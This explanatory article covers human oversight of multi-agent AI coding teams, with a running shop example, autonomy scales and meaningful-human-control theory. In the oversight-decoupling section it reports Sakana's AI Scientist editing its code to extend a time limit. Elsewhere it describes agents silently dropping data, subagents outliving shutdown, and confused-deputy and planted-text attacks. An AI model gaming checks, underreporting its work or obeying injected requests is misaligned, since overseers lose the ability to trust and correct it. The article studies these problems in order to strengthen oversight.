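# Human agency and oversight in teams of people and AI agents

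## What is a human-AI team, and what changes when it has several AI agents?

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that work interdependently towards a shared goal. The idea comes from the psychology of human teams. In most early studies, a program made a suggestion, such as a label for a photograph or a price for a house, and a person accepted or rejected it. AI agents have a wider role because they carry out tasks in many steps instead of advising on them, and some pass work to one another. The person's role then shifts towards human oversight, which means monitoring AI systems, judging what they do, and correcting or stopping them.

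### How an AI agent works

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans a step towards a goal, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats until the task is done. For example, an agent fixing a crashing program reads the error message, edits a file, runs the program and edits again if there is another error. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's AI Safety Institute, defines agents by this loop, which excludes chatbots that answer once and fixed sequences of prompts.

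The language model plans by producing text. Software called the harness turns that text into actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and returns the results to the model. The harness can also include checkpoints where the agent must wait for a person's approval. Reid and colleagues use words such as "plan" and "decide" as shorthand for outputs that would count as planning if a person had produced them, without implying anything about understanding or intent.

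Nobody can list an agent's steps in advance, because each step depends on the result of the last. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that this undermines the assumption in older research on human-AI teams that the AI's task is settled when a person invokes it. They add two more sources of uncertainty. An agent can produce fluent explanations with little evidence behind them, and its behavior may change after a model update or a change in the tools it can use. Their commentary deals with one person and one agent.

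### Several agents and an orchestrator

In a multi-agent system, two or more AI agents affect one another through their actions or messages. They might message each other directly, or one might write to a folder that another later reads. Agents that run side by side and never touch the same material are not a multi-agent system. Several copies of one agent, each with its own instructions and history, count as several agents.

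Many multi-agent systems have an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. The person often does not help decide how the task is split. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, found that in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, the language model determines when to start another agent, what task to assign it and when to collect the result. The surrounding software limits how many levels deep this delegation can go.

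The information a worker agent has depends on what the orchestrator passes on. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that translates mathematics into the language of Lean, a proof-checking program. Its orchestrator sets each worker's role, instructions, background notes, files and language model. The worker cannot see the orchestrator's conversation, so it misses anything a person said there that the orchestrator left out of the instructions and notes. Workers that run in parallel are assigned separate files to edit, but the software does not enforce this separation.

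### One task, three workers

Suppose a developer at an online shop wants to let customers save several delivery addresses instead of one. She types the request to an orchestrator, which assigns three workers. One writes the code, one tests it, and one updates the database by moving the existing addresses out of the customer records, which have room for only one address each, and into a new table.

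The developer can see her own conversation with the orchestrator, the changed files and, at the end, a report that the feature works. In Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, much of what happens in between is hidden from her unless she looks for it. Anthropic explains that the intermediate steps of a subagent (its word for such a worker) stay inside that subagent, and only the final message returns to the agent that started it. The orchestrator therefore hasn't seen those steps either, and its report to the developer is a summary of the three subagents' summaries.

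This arrangement keeps search results and logs from flooding the main conversation, as Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* points out. But if the database worker dropped a few hundred badly formatted addresses and did not mention it in its final message, that information would not reach the main conversation either.

She can look more closely with agent teams, which Claude Code offers besides subagents. According to Anthropic, the agents in a team message each other directly and coordinate through a shared task list, and the user can select a teammate from a panel, open its transcript and write to it. So she can read an agent's trace, meaning the record of its reasoning, messages and actions. Reading three traces while the agents work is harder, and there can be more than three agents. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) gives a default limit of twenty subagents at once, nested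 up to three layers deep, and recommends a separate feature for jobs that need dozens to hundreds of agents.

She also may not see the work through permission prompts, in which an agent asks a person to approve one action. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that when Claude Code acts as a coordinator, it starts its workers with their permission dialogs suppressed. The database worker would therefore not itself ask her before altering the table. According to the handbook, some of the main agent's modes that reduce prompts also override a stricter setting on a subagent, and an interactive session starts in one of those modes by default.

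### In the loop and on the loop

The usual terms for the developer's possible positions have a long history in the debate on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguished robots that use force only on a human command (human in the loop), robots that act under an operator who can override them (on the loop), and robots that act with no human input (out of the loop). It also cautioned that when an operator's supervision is too limited to matter, the human on the loop is effectively out of it, which applies well beyond weapons.

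A person in the loop must approve an AI agent's action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches and can step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) restates the distinction in terms of cause and effect. With a person in the loop, the process yields no decision without that person's contribution. With a person on the loop, the process runs by default and the person can redirect it. The change from one to the other can look small. If a computer acts only when a human approves, the human is in the loop, but if it acts unless the human vetoes within a few seconds, the human is only on the loop.

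Baum and Laux define these positions by causal role alone, and they state that a person can hold a position without doing it well. A compulsory sign-off remains a gate even when it has become pure routine. The same person can hold several positions at once. If the shop's rules require the developer's approval before new code goes live, she is in the loop for the release. While the tests run, she is on the loop if she can halt them. If, before the work began, she forbade all agents to delete customer records, she also exercised control from on the loop, because Baum and Laux count shaping in advance what agents may do as a form of such control, along with live monitoring and later review.

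### Supervising a machine and working beside one

Engineers were studying people who oversee semi-autonomous machines long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, paying particular attention to supervisory control. Under supervisory control, a person gives a machine instructions from time to time, a computer carries them out through its own sensors and motors, and the person monitors and intervenes when necessary. In one laboratory system of that period, an operator could write a short program for taking a nut off a bolt, let the arm run it, and take over at any moment by pulling the control stick.

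The developer's relationship to her orchestrator is much like the operator's to the arm. She sets a goal, checks in now and then, and can interrupt. Unlike the arm, which ran commands that the operator had entered, the orchestrator generates its own between instructions.

Working beside a machine is another relationship. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, a method for designing robots that work with people, objected that supervisory control treats cooperation as a matter of dividing up tasks and then checking on them. In joint work, what one party does depends on what the other does, over and over, and the design has to support that dependence. They derived three requirements:

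- **Observability**: each party makes its status, and what it knows of the task and the team, visible to the others.
- **Predictability**: its actions are regular enough for the others to rely on them when they plan their own.
- **Directability**: each party can direct the others' behaviour and take direction in turn.

*How to make automated systems team players*, an earlier work on automation, had already named observability and directability as features that designers must build in from the beginning. Johnson and colleagues recommended only as much of each as the joint work needs, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

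The shop's agents meet these requirements unevenly. The developer can direct a worker by opening its transcript and writing to it. She can also observe it, with effort. Predicting what it will do is hardest because, as Lou and colleagues explain, an agent's path takes shape only as it works. The requirements also apply between agents, since the testing worker needs information about what the coding worker has just changed.

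### The teams that researchers have studied

*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts 54 experiments from 53 papers, published up to April 2025, by features such as who leads, whether roles are interchangeable and how messages flow. Most of the experiments fit one of five types.

| Type of team | How it works | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One AI system recommends, one person makes the final decision | 18 |
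| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more members with different roles work as a unit and share leadership | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person and one AI system go back and forth, with different roles and one leader | 6 |
| Paired equanimity | One person and one AI system share the same role and the leadership | 4 |
| Group equanimity | Three or more members share the same role and the leadership | 3 |

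The developer's team fits none of Hughes and Habli's five types. She leads, but one AI system directs the others, and Hughes and Habli found an AI system in a managing role in only two experiments. Messages in her team pass through a central member, an arrangement that appeared in three experiments. In 34 of the papers the team was one person with one AI system, and no experiment combined several people with several AI systems. Games were the most common setting. Applying these findings to a person with an orchestrator and its workers therefore requires some care, and Hughes and Habli warn against carrying results over even between their five types.

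They also doubt that the word "team" always fits. Common definitions require the AI to have capabilities of its own and to come across as a teammate rather than a tool. Read strictly, these definitions would exclude 25 of the experiments. The broader definition, which requires only interdependent work towards a shared goal, covers the developer and her agents without implying that the agents are colleagues.

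### Where several agents work today

Most organisations that use AI agents do not yet run teams of this kind. To describe practice in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that sell agents. They found organisations using several agents, but few that had deliberately connected them, and they had not yet seen any that linked agents across business functions through explicit protocols. These consultations show a pattern but can't establish what percentage of organisations fit it. Some products do support wider coordination, such as an orchestrator from the software company ServiceNow that coordinates specialised agents across departments.

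Customer-facing agents tend to have narrow jobs and strict limits. One agent may route a customer's question to a specialist agent, but it typically hands over the whole conversation, and often only one agent is active at a time, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Inside organisations, agents that serve different employees may also interact through a shared document, calendar or codebase without anyone planning a multi-agent system.

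The main exception is coding, where commercial agents start workers in parallel under an orchestrator, as in the shop. A possible reason, based on Reid and colleagues' account of why agents work well in software, is that programs can check the output and errors surface quickly. In law, by contrast, a qualified practitioner has to judge whether the work is right.

### What several agents add

Even if a single agent did all the work of the shop's four, the developer would still face an AI system whose steps she cannot foresee. Having several agents makes three further differences. First, there is more activity, because every worker adds its own actions and messages, and this affects how many agents one person can supervise. Second, the agents pass work to one another, such as the orchestrator's instructions, the coding worker's files and the testing worker's verdict, and something can get lost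 at each transfer. Third, there can be outcomes that no single agent caused. For example, the coding worker might write sound code that expects a column called "address", while the database worker builds a sound table with a column called "delivery_address". The feature then fails, but neither worker's trace on its own contains a mistake for the developer to find.

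## What does it mean for a person to be in control of such a team?

The developer in the shop set the goal, could open any worker's transcript and could interrupt the work at any time, but the address feature still failed. Whether she was in control depends on what counts as control, and people who use agents disagree about that. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compares two Reddit communities that formed in early 2026. In r/openclaw, where people deploy agents that they host themselves, control mostly meant permissions, limits on what an agent can execute and ways to repair damage. The other community, r/moltbook, formed around a social network where AI agents post and humans mostly watch. Shi and DiFranzo interpret its discussion of control as concern about trust and about who is responsible for what an agent says. The evidence supports that interpretation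 only partly, because a single analyst assigned the themes and the statistical model that covered both communities placed 79% of the Moltbook threads under reliability. Even so, the two groups had sharply different concerns.

Both communities are concerned with human agency, a person's ability to form their own goals and judgments and use them to influence what happens. Researchers have tried to define it as a place on a scale, as an experience, and as a match between what a system does and what people have reason to want. Each definition leads to a different assessment of the developer.

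### Places on a scale

Sheridan and Verplank's study of undersea vehicles included a ten-level scale of automation. At the bottom, the human does the whole job before a computer implements the result. At the top, the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell the human. The line between a human in the loop and a human on the loop falls in the middle of the scale.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, describes the later influence of this scale. Parasuraman and colleagues refined it into a model that covers types as well as levels of automation, and the car industry's levels of driving automation showed that regulation can be based on such a scale.

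In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed the five levels that the TrustX scheme uses. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers built it to operate without user involvement, and they name each level after the role left to the user.

| Level | The user's role | What the user does | How the user can exert control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help | Owns the whole workflow |
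| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the agent | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and direction while the agent leads | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | Can approve or reject, and can choose in advance which actions need approval |
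| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs | Has only an emergency off-switch |

Designers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and they can give a very capable agent any level. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from an agent's capacity to act, which depends on its tools. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unattended has high autonomy and little capacity to act. An agent that has many tools but asks before every step has low autonomy and a lot of capacity. The shop's database worker has a lot of autonomy and capacity, since it can alter customer records and does not itself ask for permission.

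The same label can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, includes a scale by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is the "consultant" and takes a substantive role only when a human invokes it. In the five-level scale, the user is the consultant and the agent takes the initiative, so a company that promises "consultant-level" agents could mean either arrangement.

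The developer does not fit a single row of the table. She is an approver when she signs off the release. While the workers run, she is close to an observer, although she can write to them as well as switch them off. A bigger difficulty is that Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request, "human or AI", so the database worker's user is the orchestrator. If the worker had to ask the orchestrator before deleting anything, it would count as a level 4 agent with an approver, even though no person would have approved the deletion.

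This also limits a use that Feng and colleagues suggest for their levels. They propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent operates, to help engineers combine agents sensibly. A system in which every agent waited for an operator would get nothing done, and one made up entirely of level 5 agents would be hard to steer or audit. But certificates for the shop's four agents would describe how each one relates to its own user, without establishing the developer's role.

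*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) defines a Human Agency Scale with five levels of human involvement in a task. At H1 the agent handles the task alone. At H2 it needs a little human input to perform at its best, and at H3 person and agent are equal partners who do better together than either would alone. At H4 the agent cannot complete the task without human input, and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement. Between January and May 2025 the researchers surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs, and 52 AI experts rated the same tasks. In 45.2% of the occupations, H3 was the level workers wanted most often, and workers in general leaned towards more human involvement.

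The survey measured less than the scale's name suggests. It asked workers how much collaboration with an AI system a task would need to be done effectively. A task that requires someone to type in codes whenever an agent requests them would be at H5 because she is essential to it, but she has no say in what happens. Shao and colleagues caution that higher levels are not inherently better. The experts agreed with one another only moderately (0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and their ratings describe the agents of early 2025. The survey also asked about one AI system at a time. In the shop, a single request mixes levels, since copying well-formed addresses into a new table could be H1, while choosing what to do with the badly formatted ones could be H4.

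### The feeling of control

A role determines what a person can do, but psychologists also study the person's experience of doing it, which they call the sense of agency. *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency* defines this as the experience of starting and controlling one's own actions and, through them, changing things in the world. It draws on Synofzik and colleagues' distinction between a feeling of agency and a judgement of agency. The feeling arises before any reflection, from the body's movement signals and sensory feedback. The judgement is an explicit conclusion, such as "I did that", and depends more on beliefs and on social and contextual cues.

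Researchers measure people's judgement of their own agency by asking them about it. *Self-reflection, sense of agency, and underlying neural correlates* points out that the answers are biased because people misattribute agency, especially when an action turns out well.

Researchers measure the sense of agency with an effect called intentional binding, which Haggard and colleagues found. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes the original procedure. A participant watches a clock hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds. In baseline trials, she either presses a key at a moment of her choice or hears a tone, and reports where the hand was at that moment. These trials show how accurately she times each event on its own. Then her key press produces the tone, and she reports the time of one or the other. When people sense that they caused the tone, they report the press as later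 and the tone as earlier than they really were. *Mirror-gazing-induced dissociation impairs self-reported and implicit sense of agency* explains that the stronger the sense of agency, the shorter the gap seems.

This works for a key and a tone, but it is hard to see how it would work for a developer whose request changes a database an hour later, and these experiments did not involve teams of AI agents. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a review, reports work by Kumar and Srinivasan in which people who had control over the goal felt the same sense of agency however much they controlled the finer movements. If that carries over to delegation, the developer could lose control of every step and still feel in control, because she chose the goal.

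Her explicit judgement could also mislead her, since it rests on beliefs and cues, and the cues are reassuring. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control". *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data Society, starts from this promise. If the address feature appears to work, the developer will probably credit herself. She could sincerely report being in control on the same day that a few hundred addresses disappear.

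People's feelings of control are some evidence of how much control they have. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. So people can notice when they have no real options. The developer has options but lacks information, which is easy to miss if she never learns that the information exists. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partly automated driving, therefore measures both how drivers behave and how much control they report having.

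### Meaningful human control

Debates about autonomous weapons produced a more demanding standard. Campaigners and many governments wanted humans to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but nobody had worked out in detail what that meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered a philosophical account, arguing that being in the loop is not enough. An operator who presses a button each time a light goes on contributes to the outcome but may know too little to do anything else. Another operator may influence one part of a process while the morally important part happens elsewhere. The developer's sign-off could be like the second case, if the addresses went missing days before she gave it.

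Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains that on this theory a person is responsible for an action if they could recognise and respond to reasons and the decision was their own, not the product of, say, drugs or manipulation. The account turns these ideas into two conditions for systems, tracking and tracing. A "system" here includes the people, rules and institutions around the technology as well as the software.

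**Tracking** requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under the test in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), a system tracks a reason if its behaviour would have been different had the reason been different. According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, control under tracking depends on how far the machine's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons, whereas engineers usually think of control as a strong causal link between a controller and a machine. A person can therefore control a system without steering it, and steering a system does not guarantee that she controls it.

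Suppose the developer wants no customer to lose an address. The test is to imagine that she doesn't care, because the addresses are only test data. If the database worker would drop badly formatted addresses either way, the team is not tracking her reason, though it might still track a narrower one, such as her wish to have the new table ready by Friday. Baum and colleagues borrow a distinction from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio between proximal reasons, which bear on one immediate action, and distal reasons, such as plans, values and the duties of a role. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly and still fail to track its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

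One example is an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal is reasonable on its own, but over a week most of them go to students, whom she has a duty to mentor. She would reject this pattern, but she can't see it from any single refusal.

When there are several agents, they also have to pass on a person's reasons to one another. If the developer tells the orchestrator about her concern over lost addresses and the orchestrator leaves it out of its instructions to the worker, her concern cannot affect the worker's behaviour. The orchestrator may then track her reason even though the team as a whole does not.

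Baum and colleagues propose that people write down their distal reasons before the agent starts, in what they call a normative agenda. It lists the purposes of the work, the limits on what the agent may do, the considerations to weigh when no rule applies, and the cases the agent must hand back to a person. For the shop, the agenda might require that every existing address appear in the new table and that the agent stop and ask if one does not fit. After each run, the person inspects the results and revises the agenda.

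The proposal builds on Sheridan's description of supervision as planning a task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Baum and colleagues argue that reviewing an agent's every action would defeat the purpose of delegating to it, so more of the supervision has to happen before and after it acts. They concede that an agenda is useless without a mechanism that makes the agent follow it. They make a philosophical argument about a single agent and have not tested it.

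**Tracing** requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. *Meaningful human control* (2021), which tries to turn the theory into guidance for developers, specifies that this person needs a proper moral and technical understanding of the system. Kozlovski discusses the 2018 crash in which a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Declaring the safety driver responsible would not have satisfied the condition unless the driver also had the training to take on that role and the technical means to act on it.

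The developer seems the obvious candidate because her name is on the release, though she may not know that the workers started with their permission dialogs suppressed, or that the final report summarises other summaries. The engineers who built the coding agent know these things but know nothing about her customers. If tracing needs one person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for what it does, knowledge spread among several people may not be enough, and the result may be what philosophers call a responsibility gap. Much depends on how strictly one reads "understand". Kozlovski notes that the theory deliberately leaves open whether a person must grasp a system's inner logic or only how it typically behaves. On the looser reading, a developer who has used the tool for months and knows its usual failures could qualify.

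A team can meet either condition without the other. A careful database worker might preserve every address although nobody at the shop understands how it works, which would be tracking without tracing. Or an expert might understand the agents thoroughly and accept responsibility for them, while the agents keep dropping addresses.

### When reasons conflict or run out

Somebody has to determine whose reasons count before anyone can ask whether the agents track them, because people's reasons often conflict. Kozlovski gives the example of a passenger who wants to get home in time for a football match and does not mind rolling past a stop sign, which traffic law forbids. In the shop, the developer wants to launch, customers want their addresses kept, and a privacy rule might require the shop to delete old ones.

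Kozlovski's main objection is that even one person's reasons, carefully weighed, may not favour a single course of action. Suppose the worker can leave the badly formatted addresses as they are, which preserves what customers typed but breaks the delivery labels; drop them, which keeps the data clean but loses information; or halt and ask, which delays the launch. The developer has reasons for each option and might find that none outweighs the others. A team that responded perfectly to her reasons could then do any of the three, and something else, perhaps a quirk of the model's training, would determine which.

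Kozlovski argues that this is a problem for tracing as well as tracking. For example, if a customer of the shop asks what happened to their address, the developer can explain why dropping it was defensible, but not why the team did that instead of something equally defensible. The agenda can partly address this by requiring the agent to hand such cases back to a person, who can then commit to one option. But this works only if the agent recognises a close call. Feng and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about approvals, because an agent told to ask before consequential actions may not reliably identify them.

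Another objection is that tracking can fail to identify who is in control. Veluwenkamp, whose argument Baum and colleagues take up, holds that systems should track normative reasons, which count for or against an action whether or not they motivate anyone. A developer in a hurry may not be motivated by her duty to protect customers' data, but the duty still counts. Some normative reasons, however, apply to everybody. If everyone has reason to keep the data safe, a team that responds to this reason is not responding to the developer in particular, so tracking no longer identifies the person in control.

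Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons in an agenda belong to a role. The developer has this reason as the person in charge of this shop's records, even if others have reasons like it. They accept that this limits the theory to cases where somebody holds such a role. That may exclude some multi-agent systems that arise by accident, such as when agents belonging to different employees edit the same document and nobody is in charge of the agents as a group.

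### Oversight decoupling

A team can track the developer's reasons at first and later drift from them while she and the agents still agree about the state of the work. Lou and colleagues call this oversight decoupling. They start from team situation awareness, a theory that human team members coordinate well when they notice the same signs, understand them compatibly and expect similar things to happen next. The theory assumes that once people share this picture, the existing lines of authority are enough to keep the team under control.

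Lou and colleagues argue that AI agents break this link, because a person can see an agent's results without seeing its policy, the way it currently selects actions. The results look coherent and well reasoned, so the person concludes that she and the agent agree and that she is still in charge.

Suppose that at eleven the migration runs into badly formatted addresses, and the orchestrator tells the database worker to skip any that cause an error. At noon the developer reads a status report saying that the code is finished, the migration is running and the tests come next. The report is accurate, and she and the orchestrator understand the task the same way. But she doesn't know about the new rule, and she would have objected to it. A scale of autonomy would not show this loss of control, because her role has not changed, and she would have no reason to notice it.

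Something similar happened with a real agent, the AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments exceeded the time limit in testing, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Anyone who checked only whether the experiments finished would have missed this attempt.

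Lou and colleagues recommend control in stages. A person would have to authorise an agent again before it extends its plan beyond the original task, commits resources irreversibly or delegates work to outside tools. This rule would catch the skipped addresses only if the software treated skipping them as irreversible. The argument is conceptual, without data, and concerns one person working with one agent. They expect that using several agents would add mismatches between the agents. In the shop, for example, the orchestrator might mean "skip the few that fail" while the worker skips every address in an unfamiliar format.

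### What effective oversight requires

"Respond to my reasons" is hard to act on for somebody who supervises agents day to day. Two groups of researchers have set out more practical conditions. Passi and Singh, who base theirs partly on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, name four components of oversight: knowledge, observation, control and intervention. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They assume that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and conclude that a person needs causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions to do that. The two lists overlap roughly as follows.

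| Passi and Singh | Sterz and colleagues | What it would mean in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of what the system can do and how it fails | Epistemic access | The developer knows that the workers do not ask permission and that a migration can lose data |
| Observation of what the system is doing | Epistemic access | She can see how many addresses left the old table and how many reached the new one |
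| Control over how the system behaves | Causal power | The database worker can change only a copy of the records |
| Intervention in time | Causal power | She can halt the work and restore what was there before |
| No separate component | Self-control | She is alert, and free to act on her judgment |
| No separate component | Fitting intentions | She wants to protect the records as well as meet the deadline |

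Passi and Singh divide epistemic access in two, which matters with agents because the developer can know the tool well in general without knowing what it is doing at a given moment. Using several agents complicates observation the most. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five agents, had to work out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and a person checking how they reached the answer would have had to read a 7,230-word log, about as long as a research paper.

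Sterz and colleagues put more weight on the person. Someone who watches a fleet of driverless cars where nothing ever happens will eventually stop paying attention, however good the display, and so lose what they call self-control. Someone whose job rewards speed may have the wrong intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research into what makes jobs motivating, adds that designers can make fitting intentions more likely by designing work that people find meaningful, though they cannot rule out bad ones.

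Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make a person morally responsible. If so, a developer who lacks one of them does not become responsible just because her employer puts her name on the sign-off.

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a 2025 expert seminar at which a working group adopted the same four conditions. Sterz and several of her co-authors belonged to the group, so this is not independent confirmation. The group added that several people can share the work of oversight, and that oversight is the last layer of protection and depends heavily on the other layers. Nobody has yet shown by experiment how much each condition matters when a person supervises several agents.

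### Why a stop button is not enough

In the agent products that Passi and Singh have observed, builders provide many means of intervention, and sometimes of control, but neglect knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. Suppose the developer has a stop button that works. A broken one would be what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a choice that only seems to make a difference. The database worker starts moving addresses and discarding the ones that do not fit.

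If the developer doesn't know how the tool works, she expects the worker to ask before doing anything drastic. Its permission dialogs are off, so it doesn't ask. She takes the silence to mean that all is well and has no reason to press the button.

Suppose she has that knowledge but cannot observe the work. She knows that migrations can lose data, but the discarded addresses appear only in the worker's transcript. Her screen shows only that the migration is under way, as it would if nothing were wrong. She could stop every migration or none, but she can't tell which one needs stopping.

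Now suppose she does read the transcript, sees the worker discarding addresses and presses the button, but nobody set limits on the worker beforehand. When the worker halts, the discarded addresses are still gone because there is no backup, and the shop's records are split between the old place and the new one. Stopping may even have made things worse, because a half-finished migration is not a safe state. At the seminar, a group discussing driverless cars asked whether there is always a "safe state" to put the vehicle into, and another found the idea hard to define for job-matching software, which does not run in real time.

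If all three conditions hold, the same button becomes useful. The worker operates on a copy of the database, the developer compares the number of addresses before and after, and when a few hundred are missing she stops the work, discards the copy and changes the instructions. She could not have arranged all of this alone. The company that makes the coding agent determines whether discarded addresses show up on her screen, and the shop determines whether she has a copy and enough time to check it. Passi and Singh therefore hold the builders and deployers of agents responsible for oversight, as well as the user.

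## How is control divided between people and agents?

How much the developer can leave to the shop's agents depends on when she can step in, how much authority each agent has, and how readily the agents stop to ask.

### Five points at which a person can step in

Before the work starts, the developer sets the agents' goal and permissions. The goal shapes what the agents attempt, and the permissions limit the damage if they misunderstand it. The permissions still apply when she is away, whatever instructions the agents receive.

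She can then ask for a plan and approve it before anything changes. One decision covers many steps, and correcting a plan takes almost no work. But she would approve "move the existing addresses into the new table", because nobody knows yet that a few hundred are badly formatted. Conventional risk assessors sign off a full list of what a system will do, and nobody can write that list for a general-purpose agent. Reid and colleagues raise the possibility of assessing each plan instead, but leave open whether this would work.

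While an agent works, its user may have to approve individual actions. Claude Code's earlier default required approval for every file write and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, so a user couldn't start a large task and walk away. Users also see little of each action's context. A command that deletes 300 rows looks the same whether those rows are duplicates or the only copies. Reid and colleagues suggest keeping human review for consequential actions, such as purchases above a set value, and accept that even this slows the work.

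A person who only steps in to interrupt agents spends no time on them when all is well, but she has to notice when something goes wrong. With several agents, the command to stop also has to reach all of them. Reid and colleagues describe a failure in which someone shuts down a supervising agent while the agents it launched keep running unnoticed. They recommend that a supervising agent pass the shutdown signal on to the agents it launched, that agents expire after a set time, and that the platform cap how many can run at once.

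The developer can be most thorough when she reviews the work afterwards, because no agent is waiting for her, but by then she can repair only what is reversible. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to agents, therefore treats reversibility as a basic property of any task. Deleting a database or emailing a customer calls for tighter control than drafting the email.

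One control point can partly replace another. If the database worker uses a copy, the developer can check the result at the end and discard it if addresses are missing, so she doesn't need to approve each deletion. If the worker uses the live records and there is no backup, she can find out afterwards which addresses were lost but can't restore them.

### Authority down a chain of delegation

The developer deals mainly with the orchestrator, which passes the authority she gives it on to the workers. Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as transferring authority and responsibility as well as splitting up work. Their main rule for permissions is privilege attenuation, which means that an agent handing on part of its task should pass on only the permissions that part requires, and never more than it holds.

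| Member of the team | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Developer | Read, change and delete customer records; edit and release code |
| Orchestrator | Read and change a copy of the records; edit code |
| Coding worker | Edit code; no access to records |
| Database worker | Read the old addresses in the copy and write to the new table |
| Testing worker | Read the code and the copy; run tests |

An agent can have only permissions held by whoever gave it the task. No agent that the orchestrator starts, directly or through other agents, can do anything the orchestrator could not do itself. The developer can work out the worst case from the permissions she gave the orchestrator, without knowing how it will split the task. Without this rule, an agent that lacked permission to delete records could start another agent that had it.

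Tomašev and colleagues add that permissions should be set for particular operations, such as reading certain rows, as well as for whole databases. They would also restrict which permissions an agent may grant, because an agent that can use a tool well may be a poor judge of who else should use it. In high-stakes work, a permission should last only as long as the task. If an agent starts to behave suspiciously, the system should cancel its permissions and those of every agent further down the delegation chain.

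A worker can still do damage within its own permissions if it treats another agent's request as authorised. Suppose the shop lets the database worker delete rows because its job includes tidying up. The coding worker has no access to the records, but its code keeps crashing on badly formatted addresses, so it asks the database worker to remove the rows that fail. The request looks like any other instruction, so the database worker deletes them. The coding worker has caused a deletion that it had no permission to make, and nobody with authority over customer records made that decision.

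Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, and they knew of it long before language models. Reid and colleagues consider agents built on language models particularly susceptible, because developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever sends an instruction. An attacker can also make the request by planting text in a document or web page that the agent reads.

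Narrower permissions reduce the damage but can't remove the problem, because the database worker must be able to change something to be useful. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend checking at every privileged action that the person in charge authorised it. They hold that an agent's output never counts as proof of authorisation. It would therefore not be enough for the database worker to ask the coding worker whether the developer had agreed. It would need a record that the coding worker cannot write to.

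Even a properly authorised instruction can be wrong for the situation. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of orders people carry out without weighing them. In a language model, safety training and system instructions set this zone, and the model complies with any request that does not clearly break a rule. For example, "Skip the rows that fail" breaks no rule but would lose customers' addresses. If agent A instructs B and B instructs C, a small misunderstanding can pass down the chain unchallenged. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise such requests as ambiguous and to query them or refer them to a person.

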